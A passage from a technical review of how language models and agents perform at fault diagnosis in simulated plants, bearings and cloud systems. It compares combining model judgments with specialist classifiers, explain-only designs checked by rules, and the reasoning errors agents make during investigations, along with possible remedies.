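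Choosing the correct source whenever either was right would have diagnosed 974 cases correctly, or 92.76%. No real system can choose that well, but the figure shows how much combining the two sources could help. In the 394 cases where exactly one source was right, the combined answer was right 61% of the time. Choosing a source at random would have been right 50% of the time, and always choosing the specialist 75%.

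### Ignoring advice and copying it

The seven models used the advice very differently. In the table, the accuracies in the first column follow from Kim's counts.

| Model | Alone | Combined | Corrections accepted | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
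| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 kept its own diagnosis whenever it differed from the specialist's in a way that mattered. It was already as accurate as the specialist alone, so it ended up neither better nor worse than the specialist. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every correction and gave up nine of its twelve right answers, but it still finished with the highest combined accuracy, one run ahead of the specialist. This isn't evidence of good judgment, since a program that copied every label from the specialist would have scored 83.3%. The biggest losses came from models, such as Qwen 3.8, that were weak on their own but kept their own diagnoses.

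The prompt gave the models only the specialist's label, without a probability or the specialist's past accuracy, so they had no evidence that the specialist was right five times out of six.

### The specialist's false alarms

The specialist's one serious weakness was false alarms. It diagnosed a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs (56%), compared with 4.6% of cases for the language models alone and 9.7% for the combined answers. Of the 99 cases in which only the language model was right, 94 were normal runs that the specialist had called faulty. On this test, the language models could therefore improve on the specialist almost only by rejecting its false alarms.

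Splitting the results shows how much this matters.

| Share of right answers | Normal runs | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 95.4% | 58.5% |
| Combined | 90.3% | 74.9% |
| Specialist alone | 44.0% | 91.2% |

The specialist won overall because only a sixth of the runs were normal. If these rates held, the combined answer would win once normal runs exceeded about 26% of cases. In many plants, false alarms make up a larger share of the events investigated. But the estimate rests on only 25 normal runs, and engineers could probably fix such an obvious weakness in the specialist itself. The large number of missed corrections is a problem whatever the mix of cases, although the 5.9-point loss is specific to this one.

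### Attempts to fix the combination

Kim tried three remedies. The first was to tell the models that both sources could be wrong and that they should decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better, without automatically deferring to either. The second added the model's own earlier diagnosis to this instruction. The third replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

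| Version | Combined accuracy | Loss against the better single source | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 5.9 points | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Told to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 7.2 points | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Also shown its earlier answer | 72.2% | 11.1 points | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Random forest as specialist | 78.2% | 5.7 points | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

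The instructions made the models less likely to change their answers. When the prompt included their earlier answers, harmful acceptances fell to zero, but the models rejected almost three quarters of the specialist's corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, which had copied readily before, fell from 79.3% to 65.3% when the prompt included its first answer. The earlier answer came just before the request for a decision, so its position may have affected the results as much as its content.

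Kim reran four of the models with a higher reasoning setting, which improved their own diagnoses more than their use of advice. When they worked alone, their accuracy rose by 5.2 points. Their combined accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, and they still missed about half of the specialist's corrections. However, even at the higher setting, Claude Opus 5.5 typically used no reasoning tokens and GLM-5.3 used about 90, so the result is weak evidence about models that work through a case at length.

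Giving the models better physical evidence helped most, but Kim showed this on bearings, not on the chemical process. When a ball in a bearing rolls over a damaged spot, it causes a small shock. The shocks repeat at a frequency that depends on the bearing's geometry, the shaft speed and which part is damaged. In one recording, the expected frequency for outer-ring damage was 107.3 Hz, and the vibration had a strong peak at 108.4 Hz. One version of the prompt contained only a general summary of the vibration, while another added these peaks, the expected frequencies and the faults they indicate.

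The models then received a deliberately wrong diagnosis, attributed to an engineer who had inspected the equipment. Kim measured the harm as

H = P(wrong after advice | right at first) − P(wrong on repeat | right at first)

The second term removes the changes that would have happened without advice. Wrong advice overturned an average of 34% of right answers with the general summary and 9.5% with the fault frequencies. This comparison includes only cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with both prompts, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Each model had only 14 to 36 such cases.

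Physical evidence can also cause new errors. On another bearing dataset, XJTU-SY, adding it raised the share of healthy bearings that the models classified as damaged from 26% to 88%, while the share of damaged bearings classified as healthy fell from 48% to under 1%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. On the Tennessee Eastman Process, Kim regrouped the same measurements by plant unit without adding physical information, and this did not protect the models from wrong advice.

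Combining real diagnoses rarely helped on the bearings either. Of 22 comparisons with enough data, one showed a clear gain over the better single source, three showed a clear loss, and the rest were inconclusive. The clear gain came with a specialist that Kim had deliberately limited to weaker measurements.

In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), an agent investigating faults in cloud systems also often considered the true cause but chose another. The agent, based on Qwen3.7-Plus, used a tool that ranked the possible causes. The tool ranked the true cause first in more than 80% of the investigations that used it, and the agent considered the true cause in at least 96%. Even with its best set of tools, the agent chose a wrong cause in 16.4% of cases.

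### What Kim's result does not settle

The prompt may have caused some of the missed corrections. It described the specialist's label as a "case-specific prior" that was "not itself physical evidence", and it began with an instruction to use only the evidence and the reference information. Taken literally, this meant ignoring the specialist, and Claude Opus 5.5 may have done so. The later instruction to weigh both sources also favoured the evidence over the label, because the models had to judge which diagnosis the evidence supported better rather than which was more likely to be right. Kim acknowledges that the label's presentation may have led the models to discount it. A fairer test of combining diagnoses would give the models the specialist's probabilities and its record on each fault.

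The models also had to return one label without written reasoning, while an agent in a plant could request more data when it disagreed with a specialist. The test covered five faults of a simulated plant, and the specialist had learned all of them. Kim chose between the two specialists partly by how often the language models were right when the specialist was wrong, so the gap between 83% and 93% is probably wider than it would be with a typical specialist.

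The case against combining diagnoses is therefore strongest when a developer simply puts a specialist's answer in the prompt and trusts the model to use it sensibly, a design that many might try first. Six of the seven models improved when given the specialist's label, so a developer who compared the combined system only with the unaided language model would have considered it a success.

### A model that only explains

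Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested a design in which conventional detectors make the diagnosis and a language model explains it. The detectors monitor one sensor channel and attribute an unusual reading to a process change, an instrument fault or data-path corruption, or label it undetermined. The language model receives this decision, the evidence for it and a list of permitted next checks, two for each outcome. It writes two or three sentences for the operator and picks a check.

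A program examines the reply before the operator sees it. The reply must pass six rules:

1. It is in the required format, with a cause, an explanation and a next check.
2. It names the cause that the detectors decided on.
3. Every number in the explanation occurs in the facts the model received, apart from rounding.
4. The next check is one of those permitted for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause. The program looks for typical phrases and allows for negation.
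6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

For the third rule, a number x written with d decimals passes if the facts contain some number a for which

|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

If the facts contain 4.23, the model may write 4.2 but not 4.3.

When a reply breaks a rule, the operator gets a fixed template with the decision, its meaning, two lines of evidence, the times and a suitable check. The template also appears if the model fails to respond, which took at most 10.3 seconds in the tests. The operator therefore always gets text that passes the rules.

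Klymenko tried four models that run on a local computer: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. The 260 test incidents consisted of 20 for each of 13 simulated fault types. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four lacked a closing bracket.

The passing texts varied in usefulness. The smallest model included a measurement in only 14% of its explanations and mostly repeated the definition of the cause. The largest included one in 65%, but took about 15 seconds per explanation instead of a quarter of a second. A plant could show the template immediately and replace it when the longer text is ready.

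Klymenko also asked the models to decide the cause themselves, either from the detectors' evidence or from the raw readings.

| Source of the decision | From the evidence | From the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.2% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 52.3% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 51.5% | 37.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 46.5% | 5.4% |
| Always answering "instrument fault" | 38.5% | 38.5% |

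The detectors were right in 90.0% of the same incidents. Llama 3.2 and the smaller Qwen2.5 answered "instrument fault" almost every time when given raw readings, so their 38% accuracy is not evidence that they can diagnose faults. The models weren't much use as a second opinion either. The smaller Qwen2.5 would have corrected 9 of the detectors' 26 errors, but it disagreed with 89 of their 234 correct decisions.

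These figures justify not letting small models make the decision in this system, but they don't show that language models in general should only explain. The largest model had 32 billion parameters and was from a generation already old in 2026. In Kim's test, Claude Opus 5.5 matched a trained specialist without advice, though on a different task and a widely described plant.

The comparison also favours the detectors. Klymenko designed both the detectors and the simulated faults, and the detectors' rules assign each kind of evidence to a cause. For example, values outside the permitted range count as data-path corruption. The language models often attributed these values to a failing instrument, which can also produce them. The prompt defined the causes but didn't include the detectors' rules for weighing the evidence. When Klymenko added the same kinds of faults to signals recorded on a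 real water-circulation rig, the detectors found 80.8% of them and attributed 84.5% of those correctly.

### Explaining a wrong decision

The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and the models explained the wrong decisions as fluently as the right ones. Every accepted explanation gave the same cause as the detectors, because the second rule rejects any explanation that names a different one.

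Twenty of the errors concerned instrument faults. Nearly all were probably slow sensor drifts, which the detectors can almost never distinguish from a process change using only one channel. If a level sensor is drifting, the operator might then read that the level itself has changed, with correctly quoted numbers from that sensor and a recommendation to check the process. This text passes all six rules and every number in it is grounded, meaning traceable to recorded evidence, but its conclusion is false.

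The rules can also let through a poor explanation of a correct decision. Klymenko judged 46 of 50 accepted explanations faithful to the evidence. The four unfaithful explanations all came from the smaller Qwen2.5. Three described growing noise as a bias in the sensor, and the fourth described a sudden step as "bias or drift". The difference could matter to a technician deciding between recalibrating a sensor and looking for a loose connection. Two other explanations gave the 40 seconds the detectors needed for a decision as the duration of a stuck reading. They passed the third rule because the number was in the facts.

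With a sample of 50, the true share of faithful explanations could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%. Klymenko was also the only rater, and no operators judged whether the texts helped them.

Another design gives readers evidence they can use to question the decision. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to name a bearing fault and estimate the frequency of the shocks in the vibration. A program compares this estimate with the frequency that the named fault should cause, and a large difference suggests that the diagnosis is wrong. In random pairs of one wrong and one right diagnosis, the wrong one had the larger difference 97% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. The network's own confidence distinguished the two more reliably, 98% and 97% of the time, but the frequency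 check still helped among diagnoses the network was confident about.

A language model then turns the result into a maintenance report without making any diagnosis. Even with detailed prohibitions in the prompt, 10–12% of the reports contained unsupported claims. Additional training on examples reduced this to 2%. In both studies the language model followed the diagnosis well, but it was harder to stop it from adding small details that the evidence didn't support.

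### Explaining a diagnosis based on physics

An explanation is easier to check if the diagnosis is based on reasoning that an engineer can follow. PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory, uses equations for mass, momentum and energy to predict how a plant's measurements should relate to one another. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected PRO-AID to GPT-4 and tested the combination on a loop that purifies liquid sodium.

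Part of this loop is a heat exchanger in which hot sodium warms a colder stream. If heat losses are negligible, the heat that the hot stream gives up should equal the heat that the cold stream takes in. In simplified form, the difference between the two is

r = F_h(T_h,in − T_h,out) − F_c(T_c,out − T_c,in)

where F is the flow of each stream and T its temperature at the inlet or outlet. This difference, called a residual, should be close to zero. If the thermometer at the hot outlet reads 10 °C too high, the residual shifts by 10 times the hot flow although nothing in the exchanger has changed.

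One residual can't identify the faulty sensor, because an error in any of the flow or temperature measurements could disturb it. PRO-AID therefore calculates several, and in some of them it replaces a measurement with a value calculated from other sensors. Each possible fault disturbs a particular set of residuals, so PRO-AID can identify the fault by checking which residuals are disturbed.

Operators of the sodium loop added a false 10 °C to the reading from the thermometer at the exchanger's hot outlet. About a minute later, five residuals, all of which used that thermometer, had moved away from zero. A sixth, which probably used a calculated temperature instead, had not. This pattern matched only one fault, a faulty sensor at the hot outlet. GPT-4 correctly reported the diagnosis, listed the residuals and the sensors they relied on, and explained that seven other faults on the list would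 have produced different patterns.

An engineer can check that argument step by step. GPT-4 was less convincing when it described the sensor data directly. It correctly concluded that a healthy thermometer was working normally, but that didn't follow from its description, which said the readings were becoming less consistent.

Dave and colleagues showed one fault and a few sample outputs without measuring how often the explanations were correct, so this early work demonstrates the approach but does not show that it is reliable. Argonne National Laboratory has since described tests of PRO-AID on data from light-water reactors and studies with nuclear operators in a full plant simulator, but gives no accuracy figures for the explanations.

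### The case for each role

The best argument for letting the language model decide is that the specialist may have had no examples of the fault to learn from. *S2S-FDD* tested this on a rig at Cranfield University that mixes water, oil and air. The software had 500 samples of normal operation and written descriptions of the faults, but no recordings of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, identified 10 of 13 cases (77%), while guessing among the five faults would be right about 20% of the time. In one case, it ruled out a blocked air line because the air flow had risen, and diagnosed a blocked water line because the water flow had fallen to zero even though the water valve had opened further. This kind of reasoning could help at new plants and with machines that rarely fail, since both have few recordings of faults.

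Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 92%. DeepSeek-R1 missed both cases of slugging, in which liquid and gas surge alternately through the pipe. The test also provides little evidence about faults that nobody has described yet.

Combining diagnoses has the greatest potential, because the specialist and the language model make different errors, and the language model can also read maintenance records and technicians' notes. It makes most sense when the specialist is weak. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) let a language model overrule a simple probabilistic classifier on simulated vibration data and reported an accuracy gain of more than 28 points over baseline models. Kim's one clear gain on bearings also came with a weak specialist. But improving on a weak classifier doesn't show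 that the language model can tell when to trust a good one, and the missed corrections suggest that it often can't.

A plant could use both diagnoses without having the language model merge them. In Kim's data, when the two sources gave the same answer, it was right at least 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the specialist overall. The software could report agreement as a stronger diagnosis and send disagreements to an engineer with both answers. This could mean many referrals, since the sources disagreed in about 38% to 45% of cases across the seven models, but in only 20% to 27% with Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody has tested whether engineers would settle those disagreements better than the models did, and people also have trouble judging when to follow advice.

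When the specialist is good, the language model's safest role is to explain the specialist's decisions. The specialist's error rate can be measured, it always makes the same decision from the same data, and if the language model fails, the operator loses only the readable explanation. A small local language model is enough for this role, which helps plants that can't send data outside.

If the language model only explains a decision, its explanation can't be better than that decision. A classifier that has never learned a fault may assign the nearest familiar label, and the language model will then write a plausible account of the wrong fault. A specialist based on physics is less prone to this error, because a broken heat balance points to a part of the plant even if no one has recorded that failure before. It can still miss faults that its equations don't cover.

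A model that only explains diagnoses can't remove false alarms. Klymenko's detectors raised 46 false alarms per hour on recordings from the water rig with disturbed valves and pumps. An explain-only model would have written a fluent justification for each one, even though the language models in Kim's test were better at rejecting false alarms than at anything else.

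## What mistakes do agents make while investigating?

An accuracy score shows how often an agent's final answer is right, but not where an investigation went wrong. To find that out, researchers have to read the record of each investigation step by step, including which data the agent requested, what it received and what it concluded. The best evidence of this kind comes from cloud computing and computer networks, not from process plants. A cloud application consists of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. When one fails, the services that depend on it slow down or report errors, so an agent has to trace the symptoms back to their source, much as it would in a plant.

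### Sixteen types of failure

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,000 investigations of 300 faults from two cloud applications, varying the model, the way it worked and the data it received. The six models had between 3 and 104 billion parameters and are far behind current ones. Each received a set of alerts and had to rank three possible causes by likelihood. At best, the top-ranked cause had both the right component and the right type of fault 31% of the time in the smaller application and 3.5% in the larger one. Guessing would succeed about 2% and 0.1% of the time, respectively.

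Riddell and colleagues drew up a list of 16 failure types from samples of the records. GPT-5 then searched 3,073 investigations for them and found an average of about five per investigation.

| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming an unsupported causal link; relying on too little evidence; fixing on one cause too early (anchoring); drawing an invalid inference; contradicting itself |
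| Diagnostic knowledge | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that reported the symptom; blaming one of several identical components without evidence; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| Running the investigation | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating an imagined tool result as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; miscalculating |

Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to revise a belief were most clearly associated with wrong answers. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points less likely. These mistakes may not have caused the wrong answers, since a difficult fault could produce both.

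In a hypothetical example of anchoring, a controller limits a reactor's temperature by opening a cooling-water valve. The temperature rises, and the agent finds an old maintenance note about the valve sticking. It blames the valve without checking the water flow. The flow is high, so the valve is working, and the real cause is cooling water that arrives too warm.

An agent chooses evidence arbitrarily when it has no consistent reason for reading some data and ignoring the rest. In the imaginary reactor, it might open only the trends with "reactor" in their names and miss the temperature of the cooling water, which the plant files under utilities. Giving the agent more data does not reliably fix this. When Riddell and colleagues withheld alerts about the calls between services, the models usually did better, by up to 7 percentage points, because these numerous, noisy alerts had obscured rarer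 ones that mattered more.

### Blaming the loudest component

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, recorded 754 faults in two running cloud applications and saved the responses to a large set of possible tool queries. Every agent therefore investigates the same incidents but chooses what to look at. In many of the wrong diagnoses from eleven models, the agent blamed the component with the most conspicuous errors. For example, a fault in a shared database produces error messages in the services that use it, and agents blamed those services.

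A failed component may write no log at all, and some agents also treated the missing log as a lack of evidence instead of a sign of the failure.

In the imaginary reactor, warm cooling water could send extra vapour into a distillation column downstream. The most prominent alarm on the screen would then be the column's pressure alarm, and an agent that follows it will wrongly blame the column's condenser.

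### Finding the cause and then dropping it

An agent can also find the right cause and abandon it. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, which covers 375 faults in three cloud applications, Qwen3.7-Plus had considered the true cause in 84–95% of the investigations it got wrong, depending on its tools. This is a loose measure, because it counts any mention of the faulty service in the agent's reasoning or in a tool request. But a tool that ranks possible causes had often given the agent the right answer. The table shows how often the agent corrected this tool's first suggestion when it was wrong, and how often it replaced a correct suggestion with a wrong answer.

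| Tools available | Wrong suggestion corrected | Right suggestion dropped | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of causes | 2.7% | 4.2% | 82.8% |
| Ranking and raw measurements | 5.3% | 5.8% | 83.6% |
| Ranking and anomaly analysis | 3.8% | 9.3% | 78.2% |

The anomaly analysis did harm because it gave the agent a competing candidate for the root cause, the component with the most unusual readings. When the agent switched to that component, it was right 79% of the time in one application but only 5% of the time in the other two. In those two, the most unusual readings usually came from a component that the fault had affected indirectly.

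In one case, the login service had become slow and the ranking tool ranked it first, while the anomaly analysis pointed to memory use in the payment service. The agent found normal processor and memory use in the login service, concluded that its slowness was a side effect, and wrongly blamed the payment service. This is the opposite of the error in Kim's test, where models failed to correct their own wrong answers.

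An agent could make the same mistake with the imaginary reactor. Suppose the cooling-water pump is worn. The agent suspects the pump but finds that its motor current is nearly normal. It then notices that the feed valve has moved much further than usual and blames the valve, although an operator had partly closed it because the reactor was getting hot.

With the full set of tools, the agent named the right type of fault in only 56% of the cases where it found the right service. It tended to name the fault after the most visible symptom, so it labelled many memory and disk faults as processor faults. In a plant, this kind of error would send a maintenance crew to the right unit prepared for the wrong repair.

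### Right answers without enough evidence

An agent can also name the right cause without having established it. To measure this, Wang and colleagues specified for each fault which facts an investigation must establish. One service, for instance, received no traffic because it was looking for programs with a certain label, and the program it needed did not carry that label. The required facts are:

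M₁ and [M₄ or (M₂ and M₃)]

Suppose no program is connected to a service because the service looks for one label and the program carries another. An agent could confirm this by checking each label or by reading a configuration file that contains both. An agent that checks only the connection and the service's label, then reports a label mismatch, is right but has not seen the program's label.

GPT-5 diagnosed 68% of the faults correctly in both applications, but it had incomplete evidence for almost half of those correct diagnoses (33.1% of all cases in one application and 29.4% in the other). Wang and colleagues checked 100 such investigations by three models to see whether the agents had found legitimate routes that the specification had left out. The agents had found one in only 5 investigations. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source,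 and in 22 it had guessed between causes it lacked the evidence to tell apart.

One agent correctly concluded that a service was using the wrong port number for its database. It had confirmed that the connection failed but had not looked up the right port, so an engineer would still have to find out what to change. Stopping early like this will produce a wrong answer whenever a familiar message has an unusual cause.

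### Tools that fail silently

An investigation also depends on its tools working. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made tools fail while six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families carried out office tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In some trials a tool returned an error message, and in others it returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number that was 20–60% off or a list with an item missing.

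The models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent error. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked properly, so some of the silent errors they caught were probably lucky guesses. Models with extra reasoning noticed failures 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts. A language model judged whether an agent had noticed a failure, and it agreed with a human in 86% of the cases they both rated.

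Silent errors hardly changed what the agents did to files and bookings, because a wrong number that an agent only reads doesn't alter them. This is less reassuring for diagnosis, where the agent's only output is a report, which a wrong number can make wrong.

For example, the connection to a plant's cooling-water thermometer could fail while the plant's database keeps returning the last stored value. The agent would see a steady 25 °C and rule out the water supply.

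An agent's own mistakes can produce misleading evidence. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, one agent tested a connection using the wrong port number. The test therefore failed, and the agent could then mistake the failure for a symptom of the incident. In a plant, querying the wrong sensor or the wrong hour could mislead an agent in the same way.

### Faults in healthy systems

Hè (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, gave agents 96 faults in an emulated computer network and 40 cases in which the network was healthy. Without special tools, the strongest models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, reported a fault in almost every healthy case. Hè then gave the agents access to a logical model of the network, which a conventional solver uses to work out what follows from the recorded facts. False alarms fell by a factor of two to three, so the agents presumably still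 reported a fault in a third to a half of the healthy cases. Hè describes these results as preliminary.

False alarms were also common in *FactoryBench*, but the language models in Kim's test rarely raised one. Their prompt offered normal operation as an answer. Hè's agents had to inspect an incident and name the faulty devices, so their task suggested that there was a fault.

In the imaginary reactor, operators raise the production rate. The feed increases, the reaction gives off more heat, and the controller opens the cooling valve further. All of this is normal, but an agent asked for the cause of the disturbance may report that the cooling system is losing capacity.

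### Simple agents against elaborate ones

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, found that agents with a prescribed investigation did worse than simple ones. Prescribing the investigation is a natural response to these errors, and can involve fixed stages, written procedures, specialised agents for each task and possibly a vote at the end. They collected 90 cloud faults from eight public datasets and tested five published agents with prescribed steps against three simple set-ups. In the first, the model received a package of evidence and answered in a single call. In the second, it wrote its own database queries. The third was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and runs its own analysis programs.

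With three inexpensive models from 2026, the simple set-ups named the right component first in 65–77% of cases on average, and the published agents did so in 16–53%. Statistical and causal methods without a language model did so in 6–39%. Codex reached 87% with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

A fixed procedure can fail when it skips the evidence needed to find the cause. In one case, a shop's inventory service became unreachable, so the shopping-cart service reported errors. The inventory service reported none, and its traffic fell to zero. An agent with fixed procedures chose one that never reads logs, and blamed the cart. Another agent followed the chain of calls and also stopped at the cart, because it examined only the calls that each service received. A third agent, which used database queries, found 1,291 refused connections to the inventory service in the logs, confirmed that the service's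 traffic had stopped, and correctly identified the cause.

FaultExplainer's fixed choice of six variables is a similar weakness. But the comparison doesn't prove that prescribed steps cause the errors. Bi and colleagues did not test whether removing the steps improved any of the published agents, and they had to rebuild three of the five from their descriptions. Many designs of this type also date from a time when models needed more guidance. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* supports this explanation. Its strongest model located faults best when it wrote its own analysis code, while three weaker models did better with ready-made tools, gaining 14 to 45 points with the best set.

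Bi and colleagues also gave every agent the period in which the fault occurred, and they left out cases in which the data showed no sign of a fault. All 90 cases contained a fault, so their results don't measure false alarms, the weakness that Hè found in agents without special tools.

### What carries over to plants

The types of error seen in software investigations probably carry over to industrial plants better than their frequencies do. Anchoring and unnoticed tool failures are not specific to software, but how often each occurs will depend on the available evidence, and in several respects a plant provides less than a software system does.

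Agents diagnose cloud faults more easily when a log entry makes the cause nearly explicit. In the larger of the two applications in *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults, many of which leave an explicit message. It diagnosed none of the hard ones, which slow the system down while every component still appears healthy, and the best of the eleven models diagnosed only 29% of them. A fouled heat exchanger or a worn pump resembles these hard faults, since a "temperature high" alarm gives no hint of the cause. However, agents can sometimes do well without logs. In Bi and colleagues' test, the agent with database queries did best on the ten cases that had only numerical measurements, with 96% right.

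The dependencies between services in an application are also better known than those between parts of a plant. Riddell and colleagues could give their agents a complete graph of the application. A plant has drawings of its pipes, but feedback through the control loops can move a disturbance to a healthy valve, and causal graphs estimated from plant data are often wrong. Agents are therefore likely to mistake symptoms for causes more often in plants.

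The results on silent errors are especially relevant to industrial monitoring because a drifting sensor returns well-formed but wrong numbers. Its error may be much smaller than the 20–60% that Kraishan used, so the 58.8% could be optimistic. However, an agent that can compare several sensors would have an advantage that Kraishan's did not always have.

A large vessel responds slowly, so the evidence needed to identify the cause may not exist yet when the alarm goes off, and an agent that answers immediately may have to guess. But many plant disturbances develop over hours, which gives the agent time to wait and check again.

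Finally, Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful past investigations, and average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% in one application but fell from 58% to 56% in the other. Most plants have too few labelled incidents to build a library of such examples, and without one they also can't determine which of these errors their own agent makes.

### Which remedies work?

A plant could require the agent to look for counter-evidence before it names a cause. A general instruction to be careful seems to achieve little. Kraishan told two models to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, and they noticed 59.6% of silent errors, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Wang and colleagues had an agent review its diagnosis against the evidence before submitting it. Accuracy rose by two to three points, but the share of investigations with complete evidence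 did not improve.

The agent probably needs a specific test that could prove its candidate cause wrong. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, one tool collected observations that supported a given candidate. When the agent used this tool on a wrong candidate, it kept that candidate 83% of the time. The paper proposes tools that look for contrary evidence but does not test any. In Vyas and Mercangöz's acetone plant, such a tool might check the command to the hydrogen vent. If the vent has lost capacity, the controller opens it as far as it can, but if the pressure sensor reads too low, the controller keeps the vent too far closed. The command therefore helps distinguish the two causes, whereas a list of everything unusual around the reactor would fit both.

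Several copies of one model with the same data are not independent analysts. The weakest agent in Bi and colleagues' comparison used several role-playing agents and a vote, and it was right in 11% of cases with one model and 20% with another. These results don't isolate the effect of voting, because the agent's search was narrow and, with the first model, it finished only 47 of the 90 cases. Still, a vote can't recover evidence that none of the voters has read. Analysts with different methods are more promising. In Kim's test, agreement between a language model and a statistical classifier was a somewhat better sign of a correct answer than the classifier's answer alone.

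Permission to abstain has a stronger case, though nobody in these studies tested it directly. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models forced to name three causes often padded the list with weak ones. The results of *Cloud-OpsBench* also make it possible to calculate what would happen if an agent answered only when it had collected all the required evidence:

| Model and application | Accuracy on all cases | Share of cases answered | Accuracy on those |
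|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 68% | 39% | 90% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 68% | 40% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 42% | 55% | about 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 25% | 39% | about 54% |

For GPT-5 this would be a large gain in reliability, but it would leave about 60% of the incidents to people. The weaker model would still be wrong in 40% or more of its answers, because it often collected the right facts and drew the wrong conclusion. An agent in a plant would also do worse than the results in the table, because it would have to decide which evidence was necessary without knowing the cause. Wang and colleagues knew the cause when they made that decision. Engineers could help by listing the minimum evidence for the faults they can foresee.

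Running an agent several times on the same case is the easiest remedy to set up, and disagreement between the runs is a useful warning not to rely on a single answer. In Bi and colleagues' test, the two multi-step agents gave both right and wrong answers across three attempts in 32–36% of cases when run with GPT-6 Luna.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, because runs of one model share the same training, data and blind spots. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the same agents switched between right and wrong in only 7–8% of cases, although 13–16% of their answers were wrong. Most of the wrong answers must therefore have come from cases that the model failed all three times. Repetition can reveal only random errors, and a more consistent model makes fewer of them. Consistency also doesn't make an answer right, since GPT-4o listed a loss of feed A for all eleven faults in Khan and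 colleagues' test.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time for 10% of faults, and for the rest makes a random error in one run out of ten. A single run is then right 81% of the time. If three runs agree, the answer is right with probability

0.9 × 0.9³ / (0.9 × 0.9³ + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.87

even if the random errors always happen to coincide. If all of the model's errors were random, agreement would raise the figure from 81% to about 99%. Further runs would not help much, since even a hundred identical answers would leave the probability at or below 90% unless the plant had some other way to detect the faults that mislead the model every time.

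## How can a conclusion be checked against engineering knowledge?

Comparing the agent's conclusion with what a plant's engineers know can expose an error that the model makes every time, which repeating a run can't do. This knowledge doesn't come from the model, and it includes how the pipes connect, what the controllers do and how much material enters and leaves each vessel.

Putting engineering knowledge in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. Vyas and Mercangöz retested six cases in which GPT-5 nano had failed to keep their acetone plant running, adding details of the control loops, an operating manual or a description of the plant's dynamics. None of these helped consistently. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining, although the prompt included the drum's contents. A separate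 check of the finished conclusion doesn't depend on the model using the knowledge in its prompt.

A check against engineering knowledge often has to distinguish between only a few candidate faults. Vyas and Mercangöz tested three diagnostic methods on 20 fault scenarios. Depending on the method, a true fault ranked first in 14 to 18 scenarios, but all three methods ranked one in the top three in every scenario.

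The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort, and all use the same small example. A tank has a cross-section of 2 m². Its feed meter reading has risen to 10.0 m³/h, its outlet meter reads 9.0 m³/h, and its level is rising by 0.05 m per hour. An agent concludes that the root cause is a rising feed.

### Is there a path from cause to effect?

If the drawing shows no physical or control path from a proposed cause to the effect, either the conclusion is wrong or the drawing is incomplete. In the tank case, the feed pipe runs straight into the tank, so the agent's claim passes this check.

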